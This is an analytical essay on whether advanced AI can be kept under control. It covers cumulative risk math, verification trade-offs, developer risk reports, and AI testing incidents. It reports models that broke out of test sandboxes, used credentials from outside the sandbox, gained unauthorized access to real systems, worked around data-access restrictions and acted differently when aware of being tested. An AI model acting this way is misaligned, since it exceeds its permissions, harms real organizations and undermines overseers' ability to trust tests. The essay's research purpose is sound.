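Higher stakes call for lower risk. With about eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-million yearly chance of extinction amounts to an average of 8,000 deaths a year, and far more if future generations count. This is a reason for a very strict limit, but the limit would have to be zero only if extinction were infinitely bad. In that case, anything else with the slightest chance of contributing to extinction would be just as unacceptable.

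### The perpetual motion machine

Yampolskiy gave a fuller argument on the Lex Fridman podcast. *Why They Disagree* uses language models to break it into premises, so the wording below is not his own:

- Permanently controlling a superintelligence would take a perpetual safety machine, which is like a perpetual motion machine, and those are impossible.
- It would mean writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more, which nobody has done with any complex software.
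- AI systems keep improving, will eventually modify themselves, and will meet malevolent people.
- After an existential disaster there is no second chance.
- Formal verification can approach certainty but never reach it, and a self-modifying system can store parts of its code outside itself, where guarantees no longer hold.

The second step is stricter than necessary, because people can prevent a disaster by avoiding only the bugs that lead to one, or by blocking their effects. Code stored outside the agent's program is a problem for a proof about that program, but less of a problem for a runtime filter that the agent can't bypass.

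The comparison with perpetual motion adds little. Physicists reject perpetual motion machines because they would break the laws of thermodynamics, and nobody has found a similar law for safety. A better argument is that even a small yearly risk of disaster makes one nearly certain if the risk persists long enough.

### How yearly risks add up

Let *r<sub>k</sub>* be the probability of a disaster in year *k* if none has happened before. The probability of getting through *n* years is then

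(1 − *r*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *r*<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − *r<sub>n</sub>*).

| Yearly risk | Survival after 100 years | After 1,000 years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, constant | 37% | 0.004% | 0 |
| 0.1%, constant | 90% | 37% | 0 |
| 1% divided by the number of the year | 95% | 93% | 0 |
| 1% at first, halving each year | 98% | 98% | 98% |

When the risks are small, the product is close to *e* raised to minus their sum, so long-run survival depends on whether that sum is finite. In the last row, the risks of 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on add up to 2%. Every year in that row carries some risk, so survival is never guaranteed, yet humanity has a 98% chance of lasting for ever.

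In the third row, the sum grows without limit, so disaster is certain eventually. But the sum grows so slowly that the chance of survival stays above one half for more than 10<sup>29</sup> years. A proof that disaster will eventually happen would therefore not show that anyone should worry about it.

Yampolskiy's argument also depends on the claim that risk will stay high or fall too slowly. No theorem about verification shows this. Rice's theorem implies that every checker fails on some program, but it does not set a lower limit on the probability that a given agent does harm in a given year.

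*The Alignment Trap* (2025) tries to close this gap with a theorem that, under general conditions, any proof that perfect safety is impossible also applies when people allow a small error. The conditions must exclude a good deal, because such a proof does not carry over in the simple case of testing a program with unlimited inputs. No finite number of tests can show that the program never fails, but enough representative tests can show with high confidence that it rarely does.

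Nothing guarantees that the risk will fall. If the number of agents grows tenfold in a year while the risk from each one halves, the total risk rises fivefold. Engineers usually reduce risk by studying failures, as they did with bridges, but nobody can study an existential disaster afterwards.

*Why They Disagree* compares Yampolskiy's reasoning with that of Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks gradual development and countermeasures can manage such risks. Both consider extinction unacceptable. They disagree about whether capabilities will arrive slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, whether many well-behaved AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable, and whether countermeasures, which have followed earlier technologies, would help against harm that nobody recovers from. Better proofs about software wouldn't settle these disagreements, because they are about how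 AI will develop.

### The comparison with aircraft and reactors

Aviation and nuclear power both allow systems whose failure could kill many people, without requiring certainty that they won't fail. Their limits on failure rates are strict but above zero. Operators in such industries often have to present a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use under stated conditions. The evidence can include proofs, tests, past records and backup systems.

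An AI developer could write a safety case too, but some of the usual evidence is weaker for agents. A certified aircraft keeps its design until someone approves a change, whereas developers keep updating language models after testing them, as Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues point out in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*. They cite findings that further training on a few examples, even harmless ones, can erase a model's safeguards, and argue that tests of outputs alone can't guarantee alignment after an update. An agent may also behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested, which an aircraft can't do.

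The number of copies also matters. Suppose a million copies of an agent are running, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of a serious failure on any given day. On average, one copy fails per day. If the copies fail independently, ten or more will fail on the same day about once in 25,000 years. But if they share a flaw that a single event triggers in every copy, all million will fail together about once in 2,700 years. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, and so is the expected record of any single copy.

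Copies of a model share their flaws because they have the same weights. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that defects in training environments, the simulated tasks on which the company trains its models, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. When the company stopped changing these environments for about a month to overhaul them, it flagged more than 10% for problems such as broken tasks or ways to cheat. Whatever a model learns from such a defect is present in every copy.

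Aircraft of one type also share software, and aviation authorities can respond to the first accident by grounding the whole type. The same response would work for agents as long as people could still carry it out after the first serious failure.

### Which guarantees can be traded for which

Developers who can't have certainty can still choose what to give up. In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) argues that a verifier of alignment over an unlimited range of inputs can be any two of sound, complete and tractable (finishing in polynomial time), but not all three.

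| Given up | Typical method | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Tractability | Exhaustive solvers for small networks | A correct verdict, possibly after an exponentially long time |
| Completeness | Bound propagation | Reliable approvals for a limited range of inputs |
| Soundness | Test scores and attempts by testers to provoke bad behaviour | A quick verdict on any system, with some unsafe systems approved |

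Agarwal supports this with two theorems. The first combines Rice's theorem with the NP-hardness of verifying ReLU networks, and the second is about testing. In Agarwal's example, a model takes an input between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the input is above the model's single parameter *θ*, and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if *θ* is at most 0.05. Models with *θ* = 0.04 and *θ* = 0.06 give different answers only for inputs between those two numbers, so tests elsewhere can't distinguish them. Any *n* tests leave a gap at least 1/(*n* + 1) wide.

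But a verifier that can read *θ* needs no tests. It compares *θ* with 0.05, so it is sound, complete and very fast. The second theorem therefore applies only to verifiers that have no access to the model's internals. Agarwal claims that the theorem would hold even if P = NP. This is wrong for verifiers that read the weights, because if P = NP, a fast and complete verifier for ReLU networks would exist. If P ≠ NP, the three-way conflict still holds, because the first theorem alone establishes it.

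The trades are not equally dangerous. Only a verifier that gives up soundness approves unsafe systems, so only that loss bears on premise 4.

Agarwal also counts a certificate that covers only some inputs as a loss of completeness. In an experiment with a network of two inputs and 32 neurons, bound propagation could certify up to 49% of the region where the output was supposed to stay high, and failed from 64% upwards. This is weak evidence for the general conflict. The network was right on only 95% of a grid of test points, so it may violate the specification somewhere, and 32 neurons split a plane into at most 529 pieces, few enough to check one by one. But the experiment does illustrate the practical problem that a partial certificate gives no protection on inputs outside the certified range, unless a filter refuses them. Agarwal thinks making sure that the range matches real use is harder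 than the verification.

Agarwal asks anyone making a safety claim to state which property it gives up, what the remaining guarantee covers, and what that guarantee leaves out. All current methods of evaluating alignment give up soundness under this classification.

### What developers offered in 2026

Anthropic's risk reports are close to safety cases. The *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) argued that the company's models did not pose a significant risk of autonomous actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. It did not cover harm that people cause deliberately. Anthropic now publishes risk reports every three to six months.

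In its August 2026 report, Anthropic divides the argument about misalignment into graded claims. One is that unknown, severe misalignment across a wide range of situations is "very unlikely". Another is that if it does exist, catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Suppose, for illustration, that "very unlikely" means a 2% chance and "somewhat likely" means a 60% chance. The chance that the misalignment exists and that nothing would mitigate the harm is then 2% × 40% = 0.8%. The argument for "very unlikely" draws on four kinds of evidence, including experience with earlier models and the assessment of the current ones. These two are not independent, because a model that behaved well only under observation would weaken both.

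In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because recent incidents had made the company less certain. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that the rating for Mythos 5.2 in November was again low. In tests with a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated computing environment), Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. This fall is much faster than halving each year, but it covers only one kind of behaviour in tests, and awareness of being tested shaped Mythos 5.2's choices more often than any other model's.

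A word like "low" is hard to use in the calculation above. If it meant a 0.1% chance of catastrophe per model, and developers released ten such models a year, the yearly risk would be about 1%, and the chance of a century without catastrophe would be 37%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with the November rating but complains that Anthropic's risk assessments are ultimately "a function of vibes".

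The evaluation organization METR reviewed the August report's section on misalignment, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call this work relatively lightweight in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They saw only the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review. They write that Anthropic redacted nothing and that their conclusions did not change. They expect future reviews to have different terms.

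### The incidents

The incidents behind the higher rating happened during cybersecurity tests, in which models ran without their usual safeguards. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems in three cases. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access.

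Anthropic had found these cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed a fourth. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff discovered this January case in August while collecting transcripts for METR. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity.

The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of its 43 test runs (21%), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). This rate is not an estimate of how often the model would do this in ordinary use, with its safeguards on.

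Milder cases followed. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published in October 2026, describes four kinds of unintended action, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around restrictions on access to data. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact, and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

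These incidents support Yampolskiy's view that safety measures are partial and will sometimes fail. Anthropic acknowledged that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence and that its models are "not perfectly aligned". The January incident also went undiscovered for seven months, which is a long delay for anyone who relies on correcting mistakes.

But people survived these failures and learned from them. Anthropic added a runtime filter, a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers to verify that each sandbox is sealed before they begin. Aviation improved in much the same way, and the lessons here did not require a catastrophe. It is uncertain whether they carry over to more capable agents, since an agent that could cause irreversible harm might fail in ways that milder incidents don't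 reveal.

### Who has to prove what

Yampolskiy argues that computer scientists normally show that a problem is solvable before investing in it, and that nobody has published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that people can control AI. He also quotes Yudkowsky's objection that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every design anyone will ever think of, so a single counterexample would refute it. Yudkowsky adds that "impossible" can mean that a proof from stated axioms rules something out, or just that the speaker can't see how to do it.

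Yampolskiy aims for the first meaning, but his theorems are about verification, and he uses premises 3 and 4, which are not theorems, to draw conclusions about control from them. His account of normal practice is also doubtful, because Klein and colleagues verified a kernel even though computer scientists have known since 1953 that no algorithm can verify all programs.

Whether control is possible is a question of fact, and the lack of a proof for one answer doesn't show that the other is true.

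What people should have to show before they deploy an agent is a separate question. The burden of proof belongs on the developer, who exposes other people to the risk, just as an aircraft manufacturer has to satisfy a regulator before passengers board. A developer can meet this burden without certainty. A developer who fails to meet it shouldn't deploy the agent, but that failure doesn't show that nobody could control the agent.

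The developer's burden depends on what the agent can do. If an agent can only adjust a pump between two safe rates, its developer can justify a strict limit on risk by citing the pump's physical limits. For an agent that could contribute to a global catastrophe, confirming a yearly risk limit of one in a million from the record alone would take 4.6 million years without a disaster. The developer has to rely on indirect evidence and judgment instead, and a regulator can check that judgment only if it has access to the evidence and the developer can't veto that access.
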